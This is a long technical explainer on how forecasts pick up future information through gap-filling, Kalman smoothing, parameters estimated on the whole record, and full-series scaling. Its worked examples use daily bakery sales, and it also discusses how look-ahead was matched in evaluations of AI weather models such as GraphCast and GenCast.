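On Monday the innovation is 2 and the gain is 1/2, so the estimate rises by 1. During the gap the estimate stays at 11 while its variance grows by 0.5 a day. By Thursday the predicted level has twice the variance it had on Monday, so the gain rises to 2/3. Thursday's innovation is 3, so the estimate rises by 2. After ten missing days the gain would have been 6/7.

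The forecast for Friday's sales is 13. Its variance is 0.667 for the current level, plus 0.5 for Friday's step and 1 for Friday's noise, or 2.167 in total. Forecasting further ahead only requires repeating the prediction step, because future observations are missing too.

Carrying the last value forward would have put 12 in both empty cells, with nothing to show that the second is less reliable than the first. If the analyst passes these values to the filter as real sales, the filter updates twice on information it has already used. Its variance stays at 0.5 throughout the gap, although the true error variance has grown to about 1.8 by Wednesday.

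A subtler mistake is to fill the gap with the filter's own forecast and then run the update anyway, as an algorithm in *Autoregressive-Model-Based Methods for Online Time Series Prediction with Missing Values* (2019) does. The innovation is 0, so the estimate correctly stays at 11, but the update still shrinks the variance as if somebody had measured something. On Thursday the gain is then too low. The table compares the three treatments, with the last column giving the error variance that each would have on average over many such weeks:

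| Treatment of the gap | Thursday's estimate | Variance reported | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the update | 13 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fill with the filter's forecast, then update | 12.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Carry 12 forward, then update | 12.875 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

None of these treatments uses future data. The fills just make the estimate somewhat worse and the reported uncertainty too small.

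A model with a slope continues the recent rise or fall through a gap. This helps when an epidemic is growing steadily, but the uncertainty increases faster than in a model without a slope. If the slope's error has variance 0.01, it adds 0.01k² to the variance of the level after k days, which is about 0.5 after one week and 2 after two.

### When only some series are missing

If several series share a model and only some are missing, the filter can update with the rest. *11.5 Missing Values*, a textbook section, does this with a selection matrix that keeps the observed rows of y. The update equations then use the same rows of H and the matching rows and columns of R.

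Suppose two shops have predicted levels with variance 1 each and covariance 0.6, and measurement noise with variance 1. Only shop A reports, and it sells two loaves more than forecast. The gain is 1/2 for shop A and 0.6/2 = 0.3 for shop B, so A's estimated level rises by 1 and B's by 0.6. The variance falls to 0.5 for A and to 0.82 for B, although B reported nothing. If the covariance were 0, the gain for B would be 0 and its estimate would not change.

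This resembles filling gaps in one series by regressing it on another, except that B's estimate keeps its larger variance, so the filter gives more weight to B's next observation.

### Leakage through the estimated parameters

Besides the observations, the filter needs Q, R, a starting level and its variance, and the model equations. If an analyst uses the whole record to estimate or choose any of these, later observations affect every filtered value, even though the filter runs forwards. The test for imputation networks, which changes the later values, reveals this leak only if the analyst also re-estimates the parameters.

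Orphanides and van Norden (1999), in *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much parameters estimated on the whole record can change an estimate. The output gap is the percentage difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at normal capacity. Economists cannot observe it, so they often estimate it with a state-space model. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, Orphanides and van Norden ran the filter forwards on US data twice, once with parameters estimated on the whole record and once with parameters estimated only on data up to that quarter. Both runs used the 1999 version of the data, so revisions did not contribute to the difference. They measured the effect of revisions separately, by comparing the second run with one on the data as published at the time.

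| Model | Mean change from full-record parameters | Standard deviation of that change | Standard deviation of the change from data revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 2.53 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Clark | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Harvey–Jaeger | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Estimating the Watson model's parameters on the full record raised the estimated gap by 2.5 percentage points on average, and this effect varied more than the effect of data revisions. The model assumes that the economy's trend grows at a constant average rate. US growth slowed during the period, so an economist re-estimating the model each quarter kept lowering that rate, while the full-record estimate was already low in 1966. The other two models let the growth rate drift, and their estimates depended much less on later data. The study doesn't measure how much these changes in the estimated gap would improve a forecast.

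The rye loaves can be used to estimate the possible effect on forecasts. In this calculation, the local-level model has an added constant daily growth rate, while actual demand grows by one loaf a day in the first half of the record and not at all in the second. With the variances above, the gain settles at 1/2. If the assumed growth rate is wrong by d, each day adds d to the average forecast error and each update removes half of the accumulated error, so the average error settles at 2d. The MSE is then 2 + 4d².

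Soon after growth stops, a forecaster who has estimated the rate from past data still assumes growth of about one loaf a day. With d = 1, the MSE is 6. An estimate from the whole record gives about half a loaf a day, and with d = 0.5 the MSE is 3. The false skill relative to the past-only forecast is 0.5. In the first half of the record, the same leak raises the MSE from 2 to 3, but backtests usually cover the later part.

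The advantage of using the full record shrinks as the data available to the forecaster approach that record. Close agreement between real-time and full-sample estimates near the end of a sample is therefore less reassuring than it looks. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) re-estimates its model on expanding windows, the first ending in early 2015, and finds that the estimates from 2017 onwards are close to the final ones. Some of that agreement would occur with any model, because the last windows contain almost the same data as the full sample.

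Estimating variances on the full record leaks future information in a similar way. Suppose demand is stable for years and then starts to drift. A forecaster who has seen only the stable years will estimate a small Q, so the filter will react slowly when the drift begins. Estimating Q on the full record raises the gain before the drift starts.

### Starting values and the choice of model

Setting the starting level to the full-record mean also leaks future data into the filter, though the effect is usually short-lived. Each update multiplies the weight of the starting value by 1 − K. With a gain of 1/2, a thousandth of that weight is left after ten observations, but with a gain of 0.05, more than a third is left after twenty. Missing days don't reduce the weight. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by starting at the first usable observation and using that observation's noise variance as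 the starting variance.

The forecaster also chooses the sample's start date. The natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted rate at which the economy would be in balance with stable inflation. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (2020) re-estimates a model of this rate using four start dates and the same end date, and finds that the start date can strongly affect even a forward-only filter's estimates. Any fixed start date is legitimate if the forecaster could have chosen it at the time. Picking the start date with the best test results is the same mistake as picking the best of twenty methods that way.

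The form of the model is harder to date. Liberty Street Economics' *Comparing Apples to Apples* (2025) reconstructs what two models of the natural rate would have shown from the mid-1990s on, using the data available at each date as far as possible. It still calls the results "synthetic real-time" estimates, because the models' estimation methods did not exist in the 1990s. For dates before 2020 it also uses the pre-pandemic versions of the models, though the later versions, which adjust for the pandemic, give nearly identical estimates for those years.

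Anyone using such published estimates as forecasting inputs should check how they were made. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* page has separate files for real-time and current model estimates, and a backtest should use the real-time file.

Look-ahead leakage can also occur in models without a Kalman filter. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) uses a neural network to calculate the trend in US inflation directly from economic indicators. Later data can change an earlier trend value only when the network's parameters are re-estimated. For the backtest, Montes-Galdón therefore re-estimated them every month from December 2020 to November 2023. At the start of 2021, the network forecast inflation of almost 4% over the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.2%, and actual inflation was 7.3%. Monthly re-estimation makes this a better test than one that uses parameters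 estimated on the full sample. But a researcher designing a model in 2026 knows that inflation surged in 2021, and re-estimation can't remove any influence this knowledge had on the design.

### Estimating up to each cutoff, and what it costs

Lee and colleagues re-estimate their step variances every day from the observations up to that day. For each candidate Q they run the filter from the start of the record and calculate

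log-likelihood = −½ Σ (log S + v²/S),

then choose the Q with the highest value. The term v²/S penalises variances that are too small for the forecast errors, and log S penalises variances that are too large. The sum runs only over days with an observation, so this step needs no fills either. If the day has no data or the optimisation fails, they keep the last successful estimate. The same rule works in a backtest, where borrowing a later estimate instead would be a leak.

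*Missing observations in ARIMA models*, by Gómez, Maravall and Peña, describes the usual routine for filling gaps in these models. The routine skips missing values when computing the likelihood and typically ends with a smoothing algorithm. An analyst who needs forecast inputs should leave out the smoothing.

Re-estimating the parameters may take much longer than updating the state, so some forecasters do it less often. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) keeps the parameters fixed within each year and updates the state as each month's deaths come in. In the Python library statsmodels, the "append" method adds new observations to a fitted model and, by default, keeps the old parameters, re-estimating them only on request. This is safe if the first fit used only data up to the cutoff. Fitting the model once to the whole series and then extracting the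 "filtered" column is unsafe because the parameters were estimated using later data.

Forecasting models can be updated less often with little loss of accuracy. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, found that re-estimating some parameters without choosing the model form again gave similar or even better accuracy with much less computation. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, used 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition to test how often to choose the form again, and found that a fixed schedule requiring little computation did as well as choosing the form at every review. Both results are averages over many series, and a series with a sudden break may need updating sooner.

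After each re-estimation, the analyst can rerun the filter over the whole past with the new parameters, as *Online Learning of Scale Parameters in Score-Driven Filters* (2026) does before it resumes forecasting. The new forecast can use the recalculated states because they contain only information available by then. They must not replace the states used for earlier forecasts. As with revised data, a second model that takes the filtered level as an input should train on the states as originally calculated.

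### Late observations

Suppose Tuesday's sales figure, 13 loaves, turns up on Thursday evening. The filter can't simply add it to Thursday's update, because it measures Tuesday's level. The analyst goes back to Monday's stored state, which was 11 with variance 0.5, and runs the filter forwards again:

1. On Tuesday the gain is 1/2 and the estimate becomes 12, with variance 0.5.
2. Wednesday is still missing, so the estimate stays at 12 and its variance grows to 1.
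3. On Thursday the gain is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and the estimate becomes 13.2, with variance 0.6.

Thursday's forecast for Friday is now 13.2 instead of 13. The rerun also changes Wednesday's filtered estimate from 11 to 12. Although this filtered estimate uses no sales from after Wednesday, the baker could not have calculated it on Wednesday. Running the filter once over the finished record produces the 12, so a backtest needs to run the as-of query at every forecast origin.

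The same approach works for figures that are later revised. The analyst can give first releases a larger R if they are less accurate than final ones, estimating it from revisions published by the forecast date.

### Gaps that depend on the missing value

Skipping the update is right only if the gap is unrelated to the missing value. *Missing observation analysis for matrix-variate time series data* (2008) makes this condition explicit by restricting its method to observations missing at random. Weekend gaps in a testing programme meet the condition because they are caused by the calendar, not the infection rate.

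Now suppose the baker's till crashes whenever sales are above the forecast. On Tuesday the predicted level is 11 and the innovation has variance 2. A missing value then implies a positive innovation, which averages 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13. With a gain of 1/2, the estimate should rise by about 0.56, but skipping the update leaves it at 11. The filter also updates only on days when sales are at or below the forecast, so over time its estimate drifts below the true level.

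An analyst who knows why the data are missing can include the cause in the model, for example by treating a crash as an observation that sales were above the forecast. Otherwise, a later model can learn the correction from the missing-data mask.

Analysts create some gaps themselves. Lee and colleagues allow daily estimates that look unreliable to be set to missing before filtering. In a backtest, the analyst must make that decision using only what was known on the day. A jump in sales may look like an error on Tuesday and turn out by Friday to be the start of a higher level. Deleting only the jumps that later reversed would leak future information into the choice of missing values. A fixed rule is safer, such as rejecting any innovation larger than four times the square root of S.

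### Wrong noise variances

Estimating the variances from past data removes the leak but doesn't make them right. In the local-level model the gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so doubling both, along with the starting variance, leaves every forecast unchanged and doubles every reported variance. If the ratio is wrong, the forecasts suffer too, though less than one might expect. With the true values still Q = 0.5 and R = 1, a complete series gives these long-run results for the one-day forecast:

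| Q used in the filter | Gain | Actual MSE | Variance reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 2.26 | 6.85 |

Setting Q ten times too small raises the MSE by 25%, and setting it ten times too large raises it by 13%. The reported variance is much further off, at half the true value in the first case and three times the true value in the second. A wrong Q matters more during a gap, when the reported variance grows by the assumed Q every day and no observation corrects it.

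If the model is right, v²/S averages about 1 and successive innovations are uncorrelated, which gives a simple check. With the values in the table, v²/S would average 2 for the smallest Q and 0.33 for the largest.

The reported uncertainty has the same weakness in real applications. Orphanides and van Norden calculated 95% intervals around the real-time output gap. The final estimates often fell outside these intervals for the Watson model, rarely and briefly for the Harvey–Jaeger model, and never for the Clark model. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the standard intervals on some days contained the true infection rate less often than they should have. Both sets of intervals leave out the error in the estimated parameters, so they are too narrow even when the model is otherwise right.

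### Nonlinear filters

The equations above require a linear model. The extended Kalman filter approximates curved relationships with straight lines around the current estimate. An ensemble filter moves many simulated states forward and calculates the gain from their spread. A particle filter also simulates many states, then gives more weight to those that fit the new observation and usually resamples them according to those weights. All three predict before they update, so they can run through a gap in the same way as the linear filter. They also leak future information if the analyst tunes them on the whole record.

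Particle filters can also leak future information through resampling. The surviving particles are those that fitted the later observations, so their stored past paths contain information from after each date. For a forecast input, the analyst should save the weighted average on each day rather than compute it later from the surviving particles' paths.

### When a simpler method is enough

With complete data and constant variances, the gain in the local-level model soon settles at a fixed value. The filter then gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing, which moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that this method can be written as a local-level model. The rye-loaf filter's gain had already settled by Sunday, so Monday's update returned the variance to 0.5.

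Exponential smoothing can handle a short gap by leaving its estimate unchanged until the next observation. After one missing day, it would use a gain of 0.5 where the filter uses 0.6, which would raise the MSE of the next forecast from 2.1 to 2.125. The filter is hardly worth the extra work for occasional one-day gaps when only the forecast itself matters. It is more worthwhile when gaps are long, measurement accuracy varies from day to day, related series can substitute for each other, or decisions depend on the forecast's uncertainty.

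If the measurements contain almost no noise, as with a company's total assets, the gain is close to 1. In a local-level model, the filter then mostly carries the last value forward, though it still computes how uncertain that value has become.

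## Why smoothed estimates give forecasts an unfair advantage

Most programs that run a Kalman filter can also run its companion smoother, which revises each estimated level using later sales. Using the revised levels under their original dates leaks those later sales into the forecast.

### The backward pass

Rauch, Tung and Striebel published the standard smoother in 1965. It starts once the filter has reached the end of the record. The last day has no later observations, so its smoothed level equals its filtered level. The smoother then moves back one day at a time. With s and V for the smoothed level and its variance, and m, P, m′ and P′ from the filter as before, it calculates

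G = P(t)/P′(t+1)

s(t) = m(t) + G(s(t+1) − m′(t+1))

V(t) = P(t) + G²(V(t+1) − P′(t+1)).

The difference s(t+1) − m′(t+1) is how far the observations from day t+1 onwards move the estimate of that day's level from its prediction. G is the fraction of this correction that the smoother passes back to day t. It is close to 1 if the level hardly moves overnight, and close to 0 if most of the uncertainty about tomorrow's level comes from the overnight step. With several hidden quantities, G becomes the matrix PFᵀP′⁻¹, and G² in the last line becomes multiplication by G on the left and Gᵀ on the right.

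For the four days of rye-loaf sales with two days missing, the backward pass gives:

| Day | Sales | Filtered level | Its variance | G | Smoothed level | Its variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 11 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 11.5 | 0.417 |
| Tuesday | – | 11 | 1.0 | 2/3 | 12 | 0.667 |
| Wednesday | – | 11 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 12.5 | 0.75 |
| Thursday | 14 | 13 | 0.667 | – | 13 | 0.667 |

The smoother works from the bottom row up. Thursday's level of 13 is 2 above its prediction, and the smoother adds three quarters of that difference to Wednesday's level, raising it from 11 to 12.5. It then adds two thirds of Wednesday's correction of 1.5 to Tuesday's level, and half of Tuesday's correction of 1 to Monday's. The result is a straight line across the gap, much like linear interpolation.

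Suppose a backtest forecasts Thursday's sales on Wednesday evening. The filtered level gives a forecast of 11, which misses by 3, and the smoothed level gives 12.5, which misses by 1.5. Smoothing halves the error whatever Thursday's sales turn out to be. The filter adds two thirds of Thursday's innovation to Thursday's level, and the smoother adds three quarters of that to Wednesday's level, so the smoothed forecast already includes half the innovation. The expected squared error falls from 3 to 0.75.

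### The advantage in the long run

Without gaps, the filter for the rye loaves settles at K = 1/2, P = 0.5 and P′ = 1, so G = 1/2 as well. The innovations v are independent with variance 2. Tomorrow's sales are y(t+1) = m(t) + v(t+1), so a forecast from the filtered level has an MSE of 2.

Tomorrow's innovation moves tomorrow's level by half its size, and the smoother passes half of that back to today. The innovation after that has to travel back one more day, so half as much of it arrives. The smoothed level therefore differs from the filtered one by

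d(t) = v(t+1)/4 + v(t+2)/8 + v(t+3)/16 + …

Using the smoothed level as the forecast leaves the error

y(t+1) − s(t) = (3/4)v(t+1) − v(t+2)/8 − v(t+3)/16 − …

Its MSE is 2 × (9/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 + …) = 2 × 7/12 = 1.167. This is 42% below the MSE from the filtered level, so the false skill is 0.42.

A regression that receives both levels does much better, because their difference d(t) depends largely on tomorrow's innovation. The variance of d(t) is 1/6 and its covariance with v(t+1) is 1/2, so the best weight on d(t) is 3. The forecast m(t) + 3d(t) has an MSE of 2 − (1/2)²/(1/6) = 0.5, a false skill of 0.75. No valid forecast could be that accurate, because the noise in a single day's sales has variance 1, and even a baker who knew the true level in advance would have an MSE of 1.

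Removing the filtered column doesn't help if the model also receives recent sales. With these variances, the same forecast can be written as

4s(t) − 2s(t−1) − y(t),

which needs only the last two smoothed levels and today's sales. At a real origin, no later sales exist, so the smoothed level for today is just the filtered one. If the live system also keeps yesterday's level as it stood yesterday evening, the formula reduces to y(t), today's sales. That forecast has an MSE of 2.5, worse than the 2.0 the baker could have had from the filter alone.

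The relative advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. A forecast h days ahead from the filtered level has an MSE of 1.5 + 0.5h. Using the smoothed level instead subtracts 5/6 from the MSE at every horizon, which is a reduction of 42% at one day, 17% at seven days and 5% at thirty days.

### Where smoothed estimates belong

For studying the past, the smoothed level is the better estimate, with a long-run error variance of 1/3 against 1/2 for the filtered level.

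The smoothed estimate can also serve as the outcome when the true level is hidden and forecasts can't be scored against it. If the smoother's model is right, the MSE of any forecast against the true level equals its MSE against the smoothed level plus 1/3. For example, the filter's one-day forecast of the level has an MSE of 2/3 against the smoothed level and 1 against the true one. Scoring against the smoothed level lowers every method's MSE by the same amount, so it preserves their ranking but distorts their measured skill. With today's sales as the reference forecast, the filter has a skill of 0.33 against the true level and 0.43 against the smoothed one. If the smoother's model is wrong, methods that share its faults will also score too well.

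A third use of smoothed estimates is as training labels. An analyst can train a model to estimate today's level from recent sales by pairing past sales with smoothed levels. The smoother must stop at the training cutoff. If the analyst smooths the whole record first, the label for the last training day contains a quarter of the next day's innovation, and that day may be in the test period. The inputs must remain filtered. The expectation-maximization algorithm, which can estimate Q and R, also runs a smoother in every round, which is fine as long as it uses only data from before the cutoff.

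### Fixed-lag smoothing

A fixed-lag smoother revises each level for a set number of days and then leaves it alone. Most of the benefit comes quickly. For the rye loaves, the long-run error variances are:

| Sales used for day t's level | Error variance |
|---|---|
| up to day t | 0.500 |
| up to day t+1 | 0.375 |
| up to day t+2 | 0.344 |
| the whole record | 0.333 |

With a lag of one day, Monday's level is available on Tuesday evening, and any forecast made after that may use it. If it is stored under Monday's date and used in Monday's forecast, it leaks more than full smoothing does, because it contains exactly a quarter of Tuesday's innovation and nothing from later days to obscure it. Used alone, the lagged level gives an MSE of 1.125. A regression that also has the filtered level recovers Tuesday's sales exactly, with an MSE of 0.

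Fixed-lag smoothing doesn't leak future data if each estimate is dated by when it became available, but it doesn't improve the forecast either. On Tuesday evening, forecasting Wednesday from Monday's smoothed level gives an MSE of 2.125, while using Tuesday's filtered level gives 2. In a linear model with normal errors, the latest filtered state contains all the information in the data that helps to forecast. The smoothed levels are more useful as training labels or for reporting the recent level of demand.

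A weather experiment provides similar evidence. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate the state of the atmosphere from 24 hours of observations, ending three hours after the time the estimate describes. Moving the window back to end at that time made forecasts from the estimates about 3% worse and shifted their skill curves by about three hours. Waiting three hours for more observations therefore extended the forecast by about three hours, which is no net benefit to someone who needs a forecast now. The network had trained on the later window, so some of the 3% may come from the unfamiliar input.

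### Which packages smooth by default

Software for filling gaps often smooths by default. imputeTS's *Missing Value Imputation by Kalman Smoothing and State Space Models* shows that the R function na_kalman has smoothing switched on. The source file *na kalman* describes smoothing as usually the better choice for imputation. Smoothing does usually fill gaps more accurately, but it makes the filled series unsafe as a forecast input. Setting smooth = FALSE runs the filter forward only, but the function still fits its model to the entire series it receives, so the analyst has to cut the series at the forecast origin first. *Time Series Missing Value Imputation* (Moritz and Gatscha, 2025), the manual for version 3.4 of the package, also describes carrying the last observation forward, which needs no fitted model.

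The smoothing phase of SAS's state-space procedure works backwards from the end of the data. *The SSM Procedure* describes the output of this phase as full-sample estimates of the state and "interpolated" values of the series.

Functions that return the hidden state differ more. In the R package KFAS, fitted() returns smoothed estimates unless the user sets filtered = TRUE, according to the help text on Quantargo. Base R's tsSmooth always uses the whole observed series, as Ripley explains in *Use Fixed-Interval Smoothing on Time Series*. The MARSS package's tsSmooth can return one-step-ahead, filtered or smoothed values, as described in MARSS's *Smoothed and filtered x and y time series*. A function's name alone therefore does not show which observations went into its output.

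Python's statsmodels keeps both filtered and smoothed versions of each component. Its plotting function shows the smoothed version by default when one is available, whereas its prediction results default to one-step-ahead predictions. An analyst who looks at the plot may get the impression that the model detected a turning point days before it appeared in the forecasts.

You can't always tell smoothed estimates from filtered ones by looking at them. In a reply on the statsmodels mailing list, a contributor who signs as Chad points out that smoothed estimates need not look smooth. Comparing the newest values doesn't help either, because filtered and smoothed levels are the same on the last day.

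### Weather forecasts that start from later observations

Weather forecasting has the same problem on a much larger scale. Every forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analyses by combining a short forecast with all observations from a time window, much as the filter combines a prediction with the day's sales. An analysis for a time before the end of the window therefore depends on observations made after that time.

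ECMWF's ERA5 is a reanalysis covering 1940 to the present, made with one fixed model version. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for AI weather models, describe its windows as 12 hours long, running from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. The operational analyses, from which ECMWF starts its real forecasts, use only observations within three hours of the analysis time. The latest observations in each are:

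| Start of forecast | Latest in ERA5 | Latest in operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 00 UTC | 09 UTC (+9 hours) | 03 UTC (+3 hours) |
| 06 UTC | 09 UTC (+3 hours) | 09 UTC (+3 hours) |
| 12 UTC | 21 UTC (+9 hours) | 15 UTC (+3 hours) |
| 18 UTC | 21 UTC (+3 hours) | 21 UTC (+3 hours) |

The operational look-ahead is a valid form of fixed-lag smoothing. A forecast labelled 00 UTC reaches users roughly six to seven hours later, so observations from 03 UTC are available when ECMWF makes it. By contrast, nobody could start a forecast from ERA5's 00 UTC state before 09 UTC, and in practice ERA5 isn't available in real time.

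Researchers train most AI weather models on ERA5 and have usually started their test forecasts from it too. When they compare such a forecast with an operational one from 00 UTC, the AI model has six more hours of observations. At the shortest horizon, six hours, the AI forecast from 00 UTC starts from a state that reflects observations up to 09 UTC, three hours after the time being forecast.

Rasp and colleagues found signs of this advantage in forecast scores. When AI models start at 00 or 12 UTC, their error relative to that of ECMWF's forecast zigzags from one six-hour step to the next. The six-hour target lies in the same ERA5 assimilation window as the starting state, so the AI model only has to imitate the weather model behind ERA5. The twelve-hour target lies in a new window and includes information from observations that did not influence the starting state.

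### How GraphCast and GenCast matched the windows

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier, then repeats the step out to ten days. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) compared it with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. They started GraphCast only at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 and the operational analysis both use observations from up to three hours later. They also scored it only every 12 hours, so that the analyses used as outcomes had the same look-ahead. They scored each model against its own family of analyses, because scoring HRES against ERA5 would have given HRES an error at the very start of the forecast.

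The match was incomplete because HRES forecasts from 06 and 18 UTC stop after 3.75 days. For longer horizons, Lam and colleagues had to use those from 00 and 12 UTC, and they expected this to favour HRES slightly. GraphCast still did better on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and horizon.

They also ran GraphCast from 00 and 12 UTC to measure the effect of the longer look-ahead. It visibly improved the forecasts, and some improvement remained at long horizons. Rasp and colleagues put the difference at up to 5% in RMSE, which corresponds to a measured skill of about 0.10 from the extra observations alone. GraphCast's RMSE was 7–14% lower than that of HRES on one headline variable, which describes the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. An unmatched comparison could have made that lead look considerably larger.

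Two forecasts can have equal look-ahead even when that look-ahead is long. When Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with another AI model, Pangu-Weather, they started both from ERA5 at 00 and 12 UTC because the published Pangu-Weather results used those times. They left HRES out of that comparison.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to a model that produces many possible forecasts at once, comparing it with ENS, ECMWF's ensemble forecast. GenCast started from ERA5 at 06 and 18 UTC, with three hours of look-ahead, while the analyses used for ENS had three to five. This mismatch favored ENS, so it can't explain why GenCast scored better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Sea surface temperature was an exception, because ERA5 updates it once a day from a longer window, but it changes too slowly for this to matter much.

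*WeatherBench 2* starts its forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC because ENS and other baselines weren't available at 06 and 18 UTC, and because most earlier tests of AI models had used 00 and 12. Rasp and colleagues also include forecasts that ECMWF's own physical model made from ERA5 states, so that AI models can be compared with a baseline that has the same look-ahead.

### Is the effect too small to matter?

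*Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) cites Lam and colleagues' own test to argue that unequal look-ahead has only a small effect, particularly at long horizons. The study, which covers two heatwaves and a winter storm, matches the windows for one comparison of RMSE and uses all four daily start times for everything else.

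This seems reasonable for their purpose. During the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the AI models' errors in forecasts more than a week ahead were up to three times as large as in an ordinary summer, and a difference of a few percent would not change that finding. Using more start times also gave them more forecasts of a short event.

But Lam and colleagues took the same test as a reason to match the windows, because the improvement persisted. Gupta and colleagues later measured the effect in hours of lead time. Starting from ERA5 at 00 or 12 UTC gave FourCastNet3, an AI model that produces ensembles, three to six more hours than starting at 06 or 18 UTC. Their introduction says that differences in look-ahead can be worth 12 hours or more, but their experiment doesn't support that. They also equate a gain of 24 hours with about a decade of traditional model development. By that standard,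 three to six hours is about one to two and a half years of progress, enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

In the atmosphere, a better start can keep its relative advantage for several days because the initial error itself grows, roughly doubling each day according to Gupta and colleagues. The advantage shrinks once the errors approach the size of ordinary weather variations and can't grow much further. Under the rye-loaf model, it should fade quickly in relative terms, because a random walk only adds new steps to the initial error.

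### How newer systems start and how researchers score them

Newer systems increasingly start from data that a forecaster could have had at the time. According to Google Research's *FAQ* for the WeatherBench site, as of July 2026 Microsoft's Aurora and the ensemble model FGN start from operational HRES conditions. The site also has "oper." versions of GenCast, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that do the same. The developers fine-tuned GenCast and GraphCast on operational data, but Pangu-Weather runs on it unchanged.

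In 2023, Rasp and colleagues found that the operational and ERA5-started versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather scored very similarly. Most of these models' accuracy therefore doesn't depend on ERA5's longer look-ahead, though similar scores could still differ by a few percent. Rasp and colleagues recommend using the operational versions for any direct comparison with a physical model.

It also matters whether any training data come from after the test period. WeatherMesh 4, for example, was trained on data from 1971–2019 and 2021–2023 and scored on 2020.

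The newest systems replace the analysis as well as the forecast model. Gupta and colleagues' HealDA network estimates the starting state directly from observations. To compare its starting states with ERA5's, they ran FourCastNet3 from both at 06 and 18 UTC in 2022, so that both had three hours of look-ahead. The forecasts started from HealDA were at most 12 to 18 hours behind those started from ERA5. They were less than 24 hours behind ENS in a separate comparison at 00 and 12 UTC.

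Such systems make it more important which outcome forecasts are scored against, because an AI analysis can be blurrier than the real atmosphere and therefore easier to match. Gupta and colleagues scored the same humidity forecasts against ERA5 and then against HealDA's own analysis. Every system looked 12 to 24 hours better against HealDA's analysis, including ENS, which had no connection with HealDA. The choice made almost no difference for the pressure pattern at about 5.5 km. Gupta and colleagues object to scoring each system against its own analysis, as the developers of the AI system Huracan did. They recommend one fixed reference for all systems, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or direct observations. ERA5's nine-hour look-ahead does no harm when ERA5 serves as the reference.

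## Scaling, detrending and decomposing a series without future values

Analysts rarely give a model the raw series. They rescale it, remove outliers, subtract the seasonal pattern and the trend, or split it into slow and fast parts. Standard software usually does this to the whole series at once, so later values get into earlier rows, much as they do in Kalman smoothing. Each step has a causal replacement:

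| Step | Usual version | Causal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | mean and spread of the whole record | constants from the training period or the input window |
| Outlier removal | median of a window centred on the day | median of a window ending on the day |
| Seasonal adjustment | average for each month over all years | average over earlier years |
| Trend removal | one line or curve through the whole record | differences, or a new fit at each date |
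| Frequency filter | a forward pass, then a backward pass | the forward pass alone |
| Decomposition | one decomposition of the whole series | causal wavelets, or a new decomposition for each forecast |

### When full-record scaling is harmless

To standardise a series, an analyst replaces each value x with z = (x − c)/s, where c is usually the mean and s the standard deviation. If c and s come from the whole record, every scaled value depends on the future, although this makes no difference for some models.

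Take a least-squares regression with an intercept. Since

a + bx = (a + bc) + (bs)z,

every forecast that the regression can make from x it can also make from z. It therefore produces the same forecasts for any fixed c and s, just as it would with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The equivalence fails without an intercept, or with a penalty on large weights, because the size of a weight then matters.

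Scaling with the full-record mean does harm when a model can learn that 0 represents that mean. Suppose a series is a random walk over N days, with independent steps of variance 1, and the analyst subtracts this mean. Halfway through, the best forecast of the final value using only past data is the current value, which has an MSE of N/2. A rule that forecasts a return to 0 has an MSE of about N/3, so it appears to have a skill of 1/3 relative to that forecast, but only because the mean includes future values. In live use, the mean can cover only the first half, and the same rule has an MSE of 2N/3 and a skill of −1/3.

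A neural network trained on thousands of series, each centred on its own full-record mean, could easily learn that series below 0 tend to rise, though a regression fitted to the first half of this one series would not. The leak is obvious in a series with a steady trend. If sales climb steadily from 0 to 100 over the record, then a quarter of the way through they stand at 25. That is above their past mean of 12.5 but below the full-record mean of 50, so the centred value is negative only because sales rise later.

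Another common method maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2021) takes both extremes from the training set when forecasting Australian electricity load. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (Nikseresht, 2025) does the same for tourist arrivals. Test values can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling to prevent this would make the test less realistic, because a live model would face the same values. Scaling the test period separately is no better, because it uses test data and makes the same scaled value stand for different original values in each period.

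Many neural forecasters scale each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, then reverse the scaling on the forecast. This is causal as long as the window ends at the forecast origin. It can leak during training if the model forecasts from many positions within one long window, because a forecast made at position 100 of 500 would use a mean and standard deviation computed from all 500 positions. Toto, a forecasting model that Datadog released in 2025, avoids this by scaling each short block of values with statistics from only that block and earlier ones.

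### Outliers and seasonal patterns

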